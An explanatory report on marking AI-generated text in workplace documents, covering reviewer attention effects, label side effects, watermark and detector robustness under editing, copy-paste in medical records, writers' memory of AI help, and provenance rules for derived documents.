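In one study of code review, suggestions from an AI system narrowed developers' search for problems without improving it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, inserted 48 problems into a set of small programs and had 29 developers with professional experience review them. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others with a review by ChatGPT, whose comments they could keep, change or add to. ChatGPT had identified 42% of the inserted problems on average.

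Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Their finished reviews listed 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 in reviews written from scratch, but the additional issues were mostly minor. With or without ChatGPT's help, the median review included half of the inserted problems, which independent developers rated as more severe than the other issues. Starting with ChatGPT's comments did not save time either.

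The developers seem to have searched less in places ChatGPT had not mentioned. Across 24 reviews of each kind, those who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines of code, and those who started with ChatGPT's review commented on 371. If the second group had found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, they would have identified about 71% of the total instead of 50%. The problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find, but the shortfall is still large.

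This experiment is only an analogy for origin marks. Each of ChatGPT's comments described a supposed fault in a particular place, and the developer had to decide whether to accept it. Yellow highlighting on the fuel forecast would show the manager that a model wrote it, but not that anything was wrong with it. Origin marks might therefore draw attention less strongly. They might also interfere less with the search for other faults, because the manager wouldn't have a list of faults to finish and then stop looking.

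Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code themselves before looking at an automated review. The department could similarly give the manager an unmarked copy of the memo first, then turn on the highlighting for a second reading. This would take longer, and nobody has shown that it works for origin marks.

If the department also used an AI reviewer, that reviewer might not divide its attention as a person does. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a 2026 benchmark, researchers inserted four errors into each copy of a scientific paper. AI reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, so a blatant error did not measurably distract them from the others. However, the researchers did not test origin marks.

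### What people assume about unmarked text

Marking individual passages avoids a misunderstanding that a general label can cause. When Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines, readers trusted labelled headlines less, even when the headlines were true or human-written, because readers assumed AI had written the whole text. With three paragraphs marked in yellow, the manager would not assume that AI had written the other six.

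But a missing mark can mislead people too. When some items carry warnings, people tend to believe the others more, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Pennycook and colleagues found this effect with warnings on false news stories, where readers seemed to assume that a story without a warning had passed a fact check. Mitrevska and colleagues note that the effect persisted even when participants received an explanation of the labelling policy.

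Marking some items can also lower trust in the marked ones, which Jakesch and colleagues call the Replicant Effect. They showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, described as written by either a person or an AI. The AI description lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing both kinds. A memo with three of its nine paragraphs highlighted in yellow is obviously a mixture, so the highlighting could make the yellow paragraphs seem less reliable and the plain ones more reliable, even though the text hasn't changed.

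An AI-origin mark, unlike a fact-checker's warning, is not a judgement that something is false. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI labels still have side effects similar to those of warnings. The study showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, each with a claim and an image. Half of the claims were true and half of the images were AI-generated, in every combination. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and in the last group a third of the posts were mislabelled.

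The labels gave no information about whether a claim was true, but people used them as if they did. They rejected 84.9% of false claims when the accompanying AI image had a label, compared with 82.1% when it did not. However, people who saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made images. The published regression coefficients imply that accuracy fell by roughly five percentage points for these true claims and three for these false ones.

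Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average *d*′, which measures this ability separately from general suspicion, was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without. The difference was barely statistically significant. People relied on the labels even when some were wrong.

In an office, these effects are more likely to have the same direction than the same size. Participants in the survey judged each post in well under a minute and had no responsibility for the outcome. Unlike someone reading a stranger's Airbnb profile, the transport manager knows the analyst, can ask where a figure came from, and has to sign the memo.

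Höltervennhoff and colleagues also designed their posts so that a post's origin was unrelated to whether it was true. If a department's AI drafts contain more errors than its analysts' writing, the manager is right to trust the unmarked paragraphs somewhat more. But if the analyst pasted one of those paragraphs from a chatbot without declaring it, the manager would wrongly trust it more because it has no mark.

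Mitrevska and colleagues see a case for labelling human-made content as well as AI content. In the memo, the label on a plain paragraph could read "Written by the analyst, figures not checked". The manager would then have no reason to assume that a paragraph without yellow had been approved. However, the benefit of such labels in office documents is untested.

### Twenty checks for a hundred passages

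Marks could therefore help the manager find errors in AI text but make errors in human text easier to miss. Simple arithmetic shows when the gain is likely to outweigh the loss.

Suppose a stack of memos contains 100 passages and the manager has time to verify 20 of them against their sources. Suppose also that 15% of AI passages and 6% of human ones contain an error, and that verifying a passage always exposes any error in it. These rates are close to those for major errors in the InkSync emails, but the InkSync rates were per email, not per passage, so the example is only an illustration.

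With marks, and at least 20 AI passages to choose from, the manager checks only AI text and finds an average of 20 × 0.15 = 3 errors. Without marks, the manager has to choose at random. If *s* is the share of passages that AI wrote, the average number of errors found is then

20 × [0.15*s* + 0.06(1 − *s*)]

Subtracting this from 3 gives the benefit of the marks, which is 1.8(1 − *s*).

| Share written by AI | Errors in the stack | Found without marks | Found with marks | Benefit of marks |
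|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 13.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 14.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

When AI wrote a fifth of the passages, the marks nearly double the number of errors the manager finds. When AI wrote 95% of them, the manager finds about one more error for every eleven stacks, because the marks only show which five passages to skip. The benefit is also smaller when AI text is very rare. With only ten AI passages, the manager finds 0.7 more errors per stack, since half of the checks have to go to human text.

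The table leaves out errors that the manager notices just by reading. Suppose AI wrote 20% of the passages, and the manager notices 30% of the errors in passages they don't verify. The manager then finds about 3.4 errors in total without marks, and 4.4 with marks if they read just as carefully. But if the manager stops reading the unmarked text critically and catches none of its errors, the total with marks falls to 3.0, which is lower than without marks.

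In this example, the marks do harm only if the share of errors the manager notices in plain text falls from 30% to below 9%. The experiments give little reason to expect a drop that large. Even if the share halved to 15%, much as the Dutch translators' editing of plain text did, the manager would still find 3.7 errors. The 9% threshold is the same whenever AI wrote at least 20% of the text, because as the AI portion grows, the benefit of the marks and the amount of human text the manager could neglect shrink in the same proportion.

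Once AI writes nearly everything, the department needs marks that distinguish some AI passages from others, for example by showing whether anyone has verified them. Suppose AI wrote 95 of 100 passages and analysts have verified 75 of those, reducing their error rate to 3%, while the other 20 still have an error rate of 15%. On average, checking 20 passages at random would find 1.1 errors, while checking the 20 unverified AI passages would find 3. The marks help only if analysts honestly record which passages they have verified.

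### When marks become too familiar

The table assumes that the manager keeps responding to the marks. But people may pay less attention to a signal simply because they have seen it many times, which psychologists call habituation. They may also learn that a signal is rarely useful. With an error rate of 15%, a manager who verifies 20 yellow passages will find that 17 are fine, and may reasonably wonder whether to verify the next ones.

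Some of the translators had a similar experience. Several described the highlights as a distraction because they "often weren't actual mistakes". Others found errors that the highlights had missed, and began ignoring the highlights and checking every sentence. On average, the translators changed between 20% and 37% of the highlighted characters, depending on the language and the type of highlighting.

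Ignoring an unreliable signal can be sensible, but people may misjudge how useful it is. Most of the translators did not think the highlights had influenced their editing or helped them find errors, yet those with highlights fixed more of the planted errors. So if managers complain that yellow paragraphs are useless, that is weak evidence that the marks have stopped working.

The translators' comments describe distrust they learned from the highlights' mistakes, which is different from habituation. There is little evidence on habituation to origin marks themselves. The InkSync audits took five minutes and the social media survey about ten, so neither could show how people respond to a mark after seeing it every day for a year.

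The department could find out by planting a few known errors in both yellow and plain paragraphs each month, and correcting any the manager missed before the memo went further. If the manager caught fewer errors in yellow paragraphs over time but just as many in plain ones, the marks would probably be losing their effect. If the manager caught fewer in both, he or she might be tiring of reviewing in general, and changing the marks probably wouldn't help.

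## How knowledge of origin is lost through editing, copying and forgetting

A manager can respond to yellow highlighting only while it is still on the page. After the manager signs the memo, the transport department's fuel forecast will move into several more documents, and each time the department can lose some of what it knew about where the forecast came from.

### The fuel forecast in six steps

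Suppose the department has used every technique it can. A line at the foot of the memo states that AI helped to draft it. The text editor tags each character the model wrote. The file has a signed manifest and a metadata field naming the model. The model's provider has watermarked the text. The forecast then goes through six steps.

1. **Acceptance.** The analyst accepts the model's sentence, "Fuel costs will fall by 4% next year."
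2. **Rewording.** The analyst changes it to "We expect to spend 4% less on fuel next year."
3. **Pasting.** A colleague copies the new sentence into a board paper in another program.
4. **Conversion.** A clerk exports the board paper as a PDF.
5. **Summarising.** Someone condenses the paper into a one-page briefing, which states that "fuel savings will cover part of the overspend on repairs".
6. **Quotation.** A councillor's report repeats that sentence and adds "according to the board".

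| Step | Line at the foot of the memo | Character tags | Metadata field and manifest | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Stays | Stay, though the visible underline goes | Stay if the editor updates them | Present, but one sentence is too short to test |
| Rewording | Stays | Stay on a few characters | Field stays, manifest needs a new signature | Mostly gone from this sentence |
| Pasting | Left behind | Usually left behind | Left behind | Any remaining trace travels with the words |
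| Conversion | Already gone | Already gone | Already gone | Unchanged |
| Summarising | Already gone | Already gone | Already gone | Old trace gone, a new one if AI writes the summary |
| Quotation | Already gone | Already gone | Already gone | Too short to test |

Pasting loses the most information about origin. When a colleague copies a sentence from a marked memo into a board paper, the memo's footer, tags and metadata stay behind. Converting the board paper to PDF would matter more if the colleague had marked that paper too. A printed label would stay visible in the PDF, but highlighting that exists only in the editor's display would not, and the export might drop the metadata.

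Summarising can also add a misleading mark. If a model writes the briefing, the whole text may carry a new watermark, including sentences that condense the analyst's own paragraphs. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark can appear on text whose ideas or data came from somebody else. Testing the briefing would show that AI had probably worked on it, but not that the fuel forecast was the only claim AI had invented.

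By the last step, the forecast wrongly appears to come from the board, and a reader who wants to check it will probably stop there. The 4% figure is also gone, so searching for it won't turn up the councillor's report.

### When every word is human and the claim is not

Tracking the origin of each character, as InkSync does, works for small edits but fails when somebody paraphrases. Suppose the analyst deletes the model's sentence and types, "For every €100 we spent on fuel, budget €96 for the coming twelve months." The software will attribute all of this to the analyst, except for a few letters that happen to match the old sentence. But the forecast of a 4% fall still comes from the model, and there is still no evidence for it.

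Conversely, if the analyst phones the fuel supplier, confirms the 4% and leaves the model's sentence as it was, the editor still marks the sentence as entirely AI-written. The share of AI characters in a sentence is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has checked its claim.

Xiao's Reactant would not track the forecast either, because it records a person's own rewrite only as a manual change. To track it, someone would have to note that the 4% came from a model and has no source, and attach that note to the claim rather than to the characters in the text.

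### A simple model of survival

Suppose a mark survives each step with probability *p*, and that what happens at one step has no bearing on the next. The probability that it survives *k* steps is then

*p*^*k*

| Survives each step | After 3 steps | After 6 steps | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

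If people preserve a mark nine times in ten at each step, it has only a slightly better than even chance of lasting through the six steps above. For a 90% chance, they would need to preserve it 98.3% of the time at each step.

Some steps lose a mark more often than others, so each needs its own probability. Suppose the analyst types "(AI forecast, not checked)" after the sentence, so that the note can travel with the words. Using invented figures, say the note survives acceptance 95% of the time, rewording 90%, pasting 60%, conversion 99%, summarising 30% and quotation 50%. Its chance of reaching the councillor's report is the product of these, 7.6%. Perfect PDF software would raise this only to 7.7%, while a rule that got people to keep the note in 90% of summaries would triple it to 23%. An office that wants its marks to last should therefore start with the step that loses the most.

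The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they often won't be. Some offices may be careful at every step and others careless at every step. Suppose half of all marks pass through offices that never lose one, and half through offices that keep only 60% at each step. The average for a single step is 80%, so the calculation would predict that 26% of marks survive six steps. But 52% would survive, nearly all of them in the careful offices.

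Watermarks tend to violate the assumption in the other direction, because damage accumulates. A passage of 400 tokens, about 300 words, has an average *z* score of 6 if 65% of its tokens are green, as in the earlier example of a watermark. Suppose each editor replaces a fifth of the words, half of the replacements are green by chance, and the detector reports a watermark only when *z* is above 4.

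| Rounds of editing | Average *z* | Share of passages detected | Share of the previous round's detections remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 98% | – |
| 1 | 4.8 | 79% | 81% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 44% | 55% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 18% | 40% |

Anyone who measured only the first round would take *p* to be 81% and expect about half of the passages to remain detectable after three rounds, but in this example only 18% do. The first editor uses up the safety margin, so the same amount of editing by the next one makes more passages undetectable.

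### Watermarks after editing and paraphrase

Text watermarks have held up well in tests with light, random edits. *ByteMark* (2026) compared five watermarks after a program had either deleted each word with 15% probability or inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of the passage. For four of them, including Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the AUC stayed above 0.95. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

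However, *ByteMark* warns that a high AUC after editing doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold chosen for unedited text. In the 400-token example, the AUC would still be about 0.98 after three rounds of editing because the passages still score well above human writing, but the detector would miss most of them because they fall below the threshold. An office could lower the threshold, but it would then accuse more human writers.

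Paraphrasing damages watermarks much more. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested two green-list watermarks and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. They generated 30 texts with each method and had a small language model paraphrase them repeatedly, keeping only paraphrases close in meaning to the original. Among paraphrases of texts that the detector had initially recognised, all 141 from the green-list methods and 58 of 59 from SynthID-Text lost their watermark.

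This result rests on very few texts. Before any paraphrasing, the detectors recognised only nine, five and six of the 30 texts, so the 200 paraphrases all come from 20 originals. Because the detectors missed 70% to 83% of the unedited texts, the watermarking may have been weak to begin with, and a better configured watermark might have lasted longer. The low initial detection rate also matters in its own right, since nobody needs to edit a text whose watermark is already undetectable.

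In larger tests, detection was not lost as completely. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a 2025 comparison of ten watermarking methods by Liang and colleagues. Detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing, and a single paraphrase by ChatGPT reduced every method's detection rate to below 30%. Detection also depended on which model wrote the text. Under identical attacks, one method's detection rate was 86% with one model and 33% with another.

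*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that one paraphrase reduced detection of its watermark to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another, while its detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased text that had no watermark. If each further paraphrase reduced detection by the same proportion, about 4% of texts from the first model and 19% from the second would be detectable after three paraphrases. The 400-token example suggests the true figures could be lower.

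They could also be much higher with a different detector. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes one that still reached an AUC of 0.91 after eight successive paraphrases, though by then the text was of poor quality and its meaning was far from the original. One of the paper's tests used passages of 1,500 tokens, several times the length of a short briefing.

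*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) cites a proof that no strong watermark can withstand unlimited rewriting. Designers can still aim for watermarks that withstand more of it. *SAMark* (2026) proposes one meant to survive the paraphrasing of whole paragraphs, which often reorders the sentences.

The department also needs to find the watermarked part of a memo that people mostly wrote. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) tested several methods of locating such passages, and all of them did worse after human-style edits to 25% of the text than after edits to 10%.

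Outsiders can't yet measure how well the watermarks in commercial systems survive editing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, and that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely but replacing every word will. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) consider these claims consistent with published research on the method, but note that nobody outside the company can inspect its settings. When they tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on code, detection was close to chance even without edits.

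Anthropic currently offers its detector to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output. A city transport department may not qualify, and without the detector it could not use a watermark even if one survived.

### AI-text detectors after editing

Detection software that looks for a typical AI style needs no key from the provider, so the department could try it on text that has lost its marks, but editing changes the style. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Artemova and colleagues of about 6,500 texts that experts had edited. The experts' edits made AI text harder to detect, but when another model did the editing, detectors still did not classify the result as human writing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* concludes that human editing disrupts detection more than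 a change of model does.

*LLMTrace* (2025) also found that detectors were accurate when AI had filled gaps in a human text or continued one, but considerably less accurate when a person had edited AI text by hand. This is a problem for an office that wants its analysts to edit AI drafts by hand.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, tried to identify individual words that AI had changed in human writing. For training, they aligned human originals with AI-edited versions so that the detector could learn from words that AI had kept, replaced or added. The finished detector gave a changed word a higher score than an unchanged one 88.5% of the time, which is impressive because it sees only the edited text. It would still misjudge many of the several hundred words on a page, so it is too unreliable to reconstruct yellow highlighting on a memo.

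The detector's overall AI score fell when people edited AI-generated text and hardly changed when they edited human-written text. The score therefore responds to human edits, but not to checks that leave the text unchanged. It would fall if an analyst changed "4%" to "€96 for every €100", but not if the analyst phoned the supplier and changed nothing.

AI edits to human writing are also hard to recognise. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style, such as vocabulary variety and sentence length. A simple classifier using these features distinguished human from fully AI-generated text more than 90% of the time in most conditions. It was much worse at distinguishing human text from the 273,420 AI-edited texts. AI-generated writing had a much more varied vocabulary than human writing, but AI editing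 increased variety only slightly and changed other features instead.

Human editing can also cause false alarms. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. After the same edits, some detectors gave lower AI scores and others gave higher ones. If the department ran two detectors on an old memo, an editor's changes could have lowered one score and raised the other, and neither score would show who first proposed the 4%.

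### Metadata and ordinary file operations

Metadata can hold far more information than a watermark, but it is attached to the file. Anthropic attaches a signed C2PA manifest to supported file types that Claude creates, such as PNG and JPEG images. It warns that converting the format, saving the file again or taking a screenshot can remove the manifest. Anthropic gives no rates in this warning, so it does not supply a value for *p* in the survival model.

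A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, which doesn't include the manifest. When a program converts or re-saves a file, it writes a new one and may leave out fields it doesn't recognise. Even if it copies the manifest, the new file's contents may no longer match the hash. A chatbot's plain-text reply has no manifest in the first place.

The department could measure this in an afternoon by sending 20 marked files through the normal route of email, shared drive and PDF export, then checking which fields remained. The result would apply only to that route and those software versions, so someone would have to repeat the test after an update.

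### Copied text in medical records

Hospitals have had this problem for years. Doctors and nurses write a new note at nearly every encounter with a patient, often starting with text from an earlier one. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* cites a study by Wrenn and colleagues of 1,670 notes, which found that 54% of the content of progress notes and 78% of the content of residents' handover notes repeated earlier notes on the same patient.

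Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes on about two million patients at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Their program counted a word as duplicate if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of nearly 33 billion words were duplicates. The share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in those written in 2020.

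The program couldn't detect paraphrases, so the real amount of repeated information is probably higher. But some of the matches came from shared templates rather than from text copied from a colleague.

Steinkamp and colleagues found that about 46% of the duplicate text came from a note by a different author. They treated the most recent note with the same words as the source. If a doctor copies a colleague's sentence on Tuesday, then copies it again from their own note on Wednesday, Wednesday's copy counts as the doctor's own text. One more copy can therefore obscure the original source even in a study designed to find it, and the share of duplicate text that somebody else originally wrote may be larger than 46%.

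Steinkamp and colleagues describe copied mistakes that spread through a record until nobody can correct them all, partly because the software has no way to mark a statement as wrong. But they regard copying as a rational response to software that demands a new document each time, and warn that banning it would leave important facts scattered across hundreds of notes. The colleague who pasted the fuel forecast into the board paper was acting just as reasonably.

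*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined 60,127 notes from one intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of copied text in notes by residents, who are doctors in training, rose from 42% to 56%. The researchers then compared the copied text in 173 notes by residents with test results, medication records and orders. They found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

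Some of these sentences were true when a doctor first wrote them. One note recorded that the team was stopping a drug, but the patient had since got worse and was receiving it again. Such out-of-date statements made up 11% of the errors and were more common in notes with more copied text. Another 28% contradicted the record. For example, one note said "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, but the patient had been scanned twice in the past 24 hours. The fuel forecast could also become out of date if someone reuses last year's board paper, because "next year" would then refer to a different year.

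The reviewer checked only the copied text, so the study doesn't show that copied text is less accurate than typed text. Omissions made up 61% of the errors, but some of the facts that seemed missing may have been in the typed or templated text, which was hidden from the reviewer. Only one person reviewed the notes.

Of the 173 notes, 79 contained text from another author, and in 18 someone else had written the whole description of the physical examination. The doctor who signed may well have examined the patient and found the same things, but a reader can't tell from the text whether that happened.

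The unit used Epic, a medical records system that classifies every character in a note by its source, and the researchers could highlight the copied text in any note. Most notes still contained copied errors. An office that installs an editor like InkSync should therefore not expect the stored tags to prevent mistakes unless somebody checks them and acts on what they find.

These studies measured copying by people. Many hospitals now use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note, but according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, little research has compared those drafts with the notes that clinicians sign. That makes it hard to estimate how much AI wording enters the record unchanged, where the next doctor can copy it.

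### What writers remember a week later

When all the marks are gone, the department can still ask the analyst where the text came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such answers are.

In the experiment, 184 people in the United States and Britain worked on eight practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans. They produced five ideas for each problem, each in one to three keywords, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They had to use a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and worked alone on the rest. This created four workflows, because either the person or the chatbot could supply the idea, and either could supply the wording.

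About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had used AI for the idea and for the wording, and how sure they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about remembering their earlier work.

Overall, participants correctly identified the source of 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences. The table gives estimates for each workflow from the researchers' statistical model, which don't average exactly to those raw rates. The estimates are more useful for comparing workflows than for determining the precise level of accuracy.

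| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The paper's summary reports that the odds of correctly identifying an idea's source were 95% lower when AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the person supplied the idea and AI wrote the sentence. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a fall in odds differs from a fall in accuracy. For people who did everything themselves, the odds were 92.4/7.6, or about 12 to 1. For an AI idea in the person's own words, they were 37.7/62.3, or about 0.6 to 1, and accuracy was 55 percentage points lower. For a person's idea in AI's words, the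 odds were about 1.8 to 1 and accuracy was 28 points lower.

These losses are still large. Guessing between two possible answers would give 50% accuracy, so 37.7% means that people mostly claimed the AI's ideas as their own once they had put them into words. The analyst who rewords the fuel forecast is in this position. People were less confused when they used AI for both stages, perhaps because the wording was then a correct clue to the idea's source.

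The researchers also estimated that when people had forgotten the source of an idea, they guessed "on my own" 57% of the time, and when they had forgotten the source of a sentence, they guessed AI 60% of the time. Many participants said they had used writing style as a clue, which helps with a sentence but can mislead someone about the idea behind it.

An analyst might do better than these participants, who switched between working alone and using a chatbot dozens of times in one session, on problems unrelated to their jobs, and couldn't look at their chat history. An analyst who asked a model for three paragraphs on one afternoon has less to mix up. But the department might not ask until November, months after the memo, and the study didn't test a delay longer than about a week.

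Forgetting makes voluntary declarations less complete even when staff are honest. Suppose 90% of analysts are willing to declare AI ideas they have put into their own words, but don't write the declaration until a week later. If they remember as well as the participants did, they will declare only about 34% of those ideas.

Asking the analysts how sure they are would not help much. Participants overestimated their overall accuracy by a relative 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. When AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, their confidence averaged 80%, but they were no more likely to be right when they were more confident.

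## Which marks a derived document should inherit

Suppose the transport department solves all of these problems, so that its software never drops a mark and its staff never forget where an idea came from. Somebody must still decide which marks a new document takes over from its sources. That decision is a carry-forward rule, and an office could reasonably consider any of four:

- The any-source rule marks a whole document if any of its sources contains AI text.
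- The threshold rule marks a whole document only if AI wrote at least a set share of its words, say half.
- The passage rule marks each AI passage that somebody copies into the document, and nothing else.
- The clearing rule starts with the same passage marks but removes a mark once a person has checked the passage and recorded the check.

### One board paper under four rules

Suppose the colleague's board paper has 1,000 words and draws on three sources. From the budget memo, the colleague copies the fuel forecast and two paragraphs that the analyst wrote without AI. An engineer's report, also written without AI, supplies a section on the condition of the vans. The third source is a model-written summary of residents' comments. An officer checked the summary against the original comments and recorded the check. The colleague then adds a recommendation to spend the expected fuel savings on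 repairs.

| Passage | Words | Writer | Any-source | Threshold (50%) | Passage | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' comments | 250 | AI, checked | Marked | – | Marked | – |
| Fuel forecast | 100 | AI, unchecked | Marked | – | Marked | Marked |
| Spending to date | 200 | Analyst | Marked | – | – | – |
| Condition of the vans | 350 | Engineer | Marked | – | – | – |
| Recommendation | 100 | Colleague | Marked | – | – | – |
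| Words marked | | | 1,000 | 0 | 350 | 100 |

No passage is treated the same way under all four rules. AI wrote 35% of the paper, so the threshold rule leaves it unmarked, and the board gets no warning about the fuel forecast, the one AI passage that nobody has checked. The any-source rule marks the forecast, but it also marks the engineer's account of the vans. The passage and clearing rules differ only on the residents' comments, where the officer's check removes the mark under the clearing rule but not under the passage rule.

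It is harder to decide whether the recommendation should inherit the mark. The colleague wrote all of it, but it depends on the forecast, because there are no savings to spend if the forecast is wrong. Only the any-source rule marks the recommendation, and that rule also marks the part about the vans.

### Why one rule marks everything and another is easy to escape

The any-source rule is simple and never misses an AI passage, but its marks multiply. Suppose 10% of an office's documents are AI-written, and that each new document takes equal amounts of text from three earlier ones chosen at random. If *m* is the share of earlier documents with a mark, the share of new ones with a mark is

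1 − (1 − *m*)³

The share of documents carrying a mark then rises to 27% in the next generation, 61% in the second and 94% in the third. This happens even if nobody in the office uses AI again and the average share of AI words stays at 10% throughout. By the third generation, so many documents are marked that the marks can't help a manager choose what to check.

Security software that tracks the flow of information has the same difficulty. It gives each piece of data a label, such as "public" or "secret", and gives anything computed from several pieces the most restrictive of their labels. Over time, more data ends up with the top label, a problem known as label creep. Designers therefore let a trusted person or program lower a label, much as a recorded check removes a mark under the clearing rule.

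A threshold stops marks from spreading too far, and it leaves a long report with one AI-suggested phrase unmarked. But people can get below it with edits that change nothing of substance. Suppose the department sets the threshold at 30%, which means the board paper is marked. The colleague could replace 51 of the 350 AI words with synonyms, which lowers the AI share to 29.9%, or keep every AI word and add 167 words of standard introduction. Either edit would remove the mark without adding any support for the fuel forecast.

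Further copying makes this worse. Suppose someone circulates the fuel forecast from the now unmarked board paper as a one-page note. AI wrote nearly all of the note, but it may go unmarked because its source was unmarked. The office can prevent this by recording which words AI wrote in documents that fall below the threshold. But that record is already a set of passage marks, so the threshold decides only whether readers see a label.

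The passage rule still needs a threshold, because someone has to decide when a heavily edited AI sentence no longer counts as AI-written. But a bad decision affects only that sentence rather than the whole paper.

### Copied from a source, or dependent on it

Database researchers can describe the trouble with the recommendation more exactly. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance for a piece of data in a query result. Where-provenance is the place the data was extracted from, and why-provenance is the source data that influenced its inclusion in the result.

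*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A customer asks for the phone numbers of agencies that offer boat tours, and the result includes BayTours, 415-1200. The database copied that number from the table of agencies, so that table is its where-provenance. But the number is in the result only because BayTours offers a boat tour. It offers two, to Santa Cruz and Monterey, and either would be enough to include the number.

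Cheney and colleagues use "witness" to mean a set of entries sufficient to produce a result. Here, BayTours's agency entry forms one witness with its Santa Cruz tour and another with its Monterey tour. BayTours stays in the result if it cancels one tour but disappears if it cancels both, even though nobody has changed its phone number.

The passage rule follows where-provenance. It marks the fuel forecast, which the colleague copied, but not the recommendation, which the colleague didn't copy from anywhere. In terms of why-provenance, the recommendation has one witness, made up of the fuel forecast and the overspend on repairs, so it doesn't hold without the forecast. The any-source rule captures this dependence only by treating every sentence in the paper as if it depended on every source.

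Suppose the colleague now obtains a quotation from the fuel supplier that also implies a 4% fall. Together with the overspend, the quotation would support the recommendation even if the department withdrew the AI forecast. The forecast's wording still came from a model, so a good check can change the evidence for a claim without changing the source of its wording.

The theory fits prose only loosely. A database can work out witnesses because a query is an exact instruction, but a recommendation isn't produced by a query, so the colleague would have to note what it depends on. Buneman and colleagues warn in the slides for a talk, *Data Provenance* (2001), that "Data provenance ≠ document provenance".

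Where-provenance also has its own weakness, because two queries with identical results can copy the same value from different places. Likewise, if "fuel costs will fall by 4%" appears in both the AI-drafted memo and the supplier's email, whether the sentence gets a mark depends on which one the colleague copied it from. DBNotes, a system for attaching notes to database entries, has a setting that gathers the notes from every equivalent query. An office could do something similar by searching all of a document's sources for matching sentences.

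Cheney and colleagues also separate eager systems, which carry annotations along with the data, from lazy ones, which reconstruct provenance when somebody asks. Lazy tracking needs no extra work at the time of copying, but it fails if the source is no longer available. To use it, the department would have to keep every draft, and a person's rewording is much harder to reconstruct than a query.

### Describing the steps with entities, activities and agents

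An office needs a vocabulary to record dependence of this kind. *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, provides one with three basic types. An entity is a thing with a history, such as the original AI draft, one version of the memo, or the board paper. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, as drafting, copying and checking do. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

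In the standard's terms, a drafting activity generated the fuel forecast, and the language model was associated with that activity as a software agent. The model acted on behalf of the analyst, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome under the standard's definition of delegation. The board paper's version of the forecast is a quotation, defined as a repeat of some or all of an earlier entity. A new version of the memo is a revision, which implies that it keeps "substantial content from the original", though the standard gives no percentage for "substantial".

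W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates the use of such records with a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The blogger looks up the chart's history and finds the government dataset behind it, the step that grouped the data by region, and the name of the person who did the grouping and drew the chart. With a similar record, a councillor who doubted the 4% figure could trace it from the board paper back to the analyst's request to the model.

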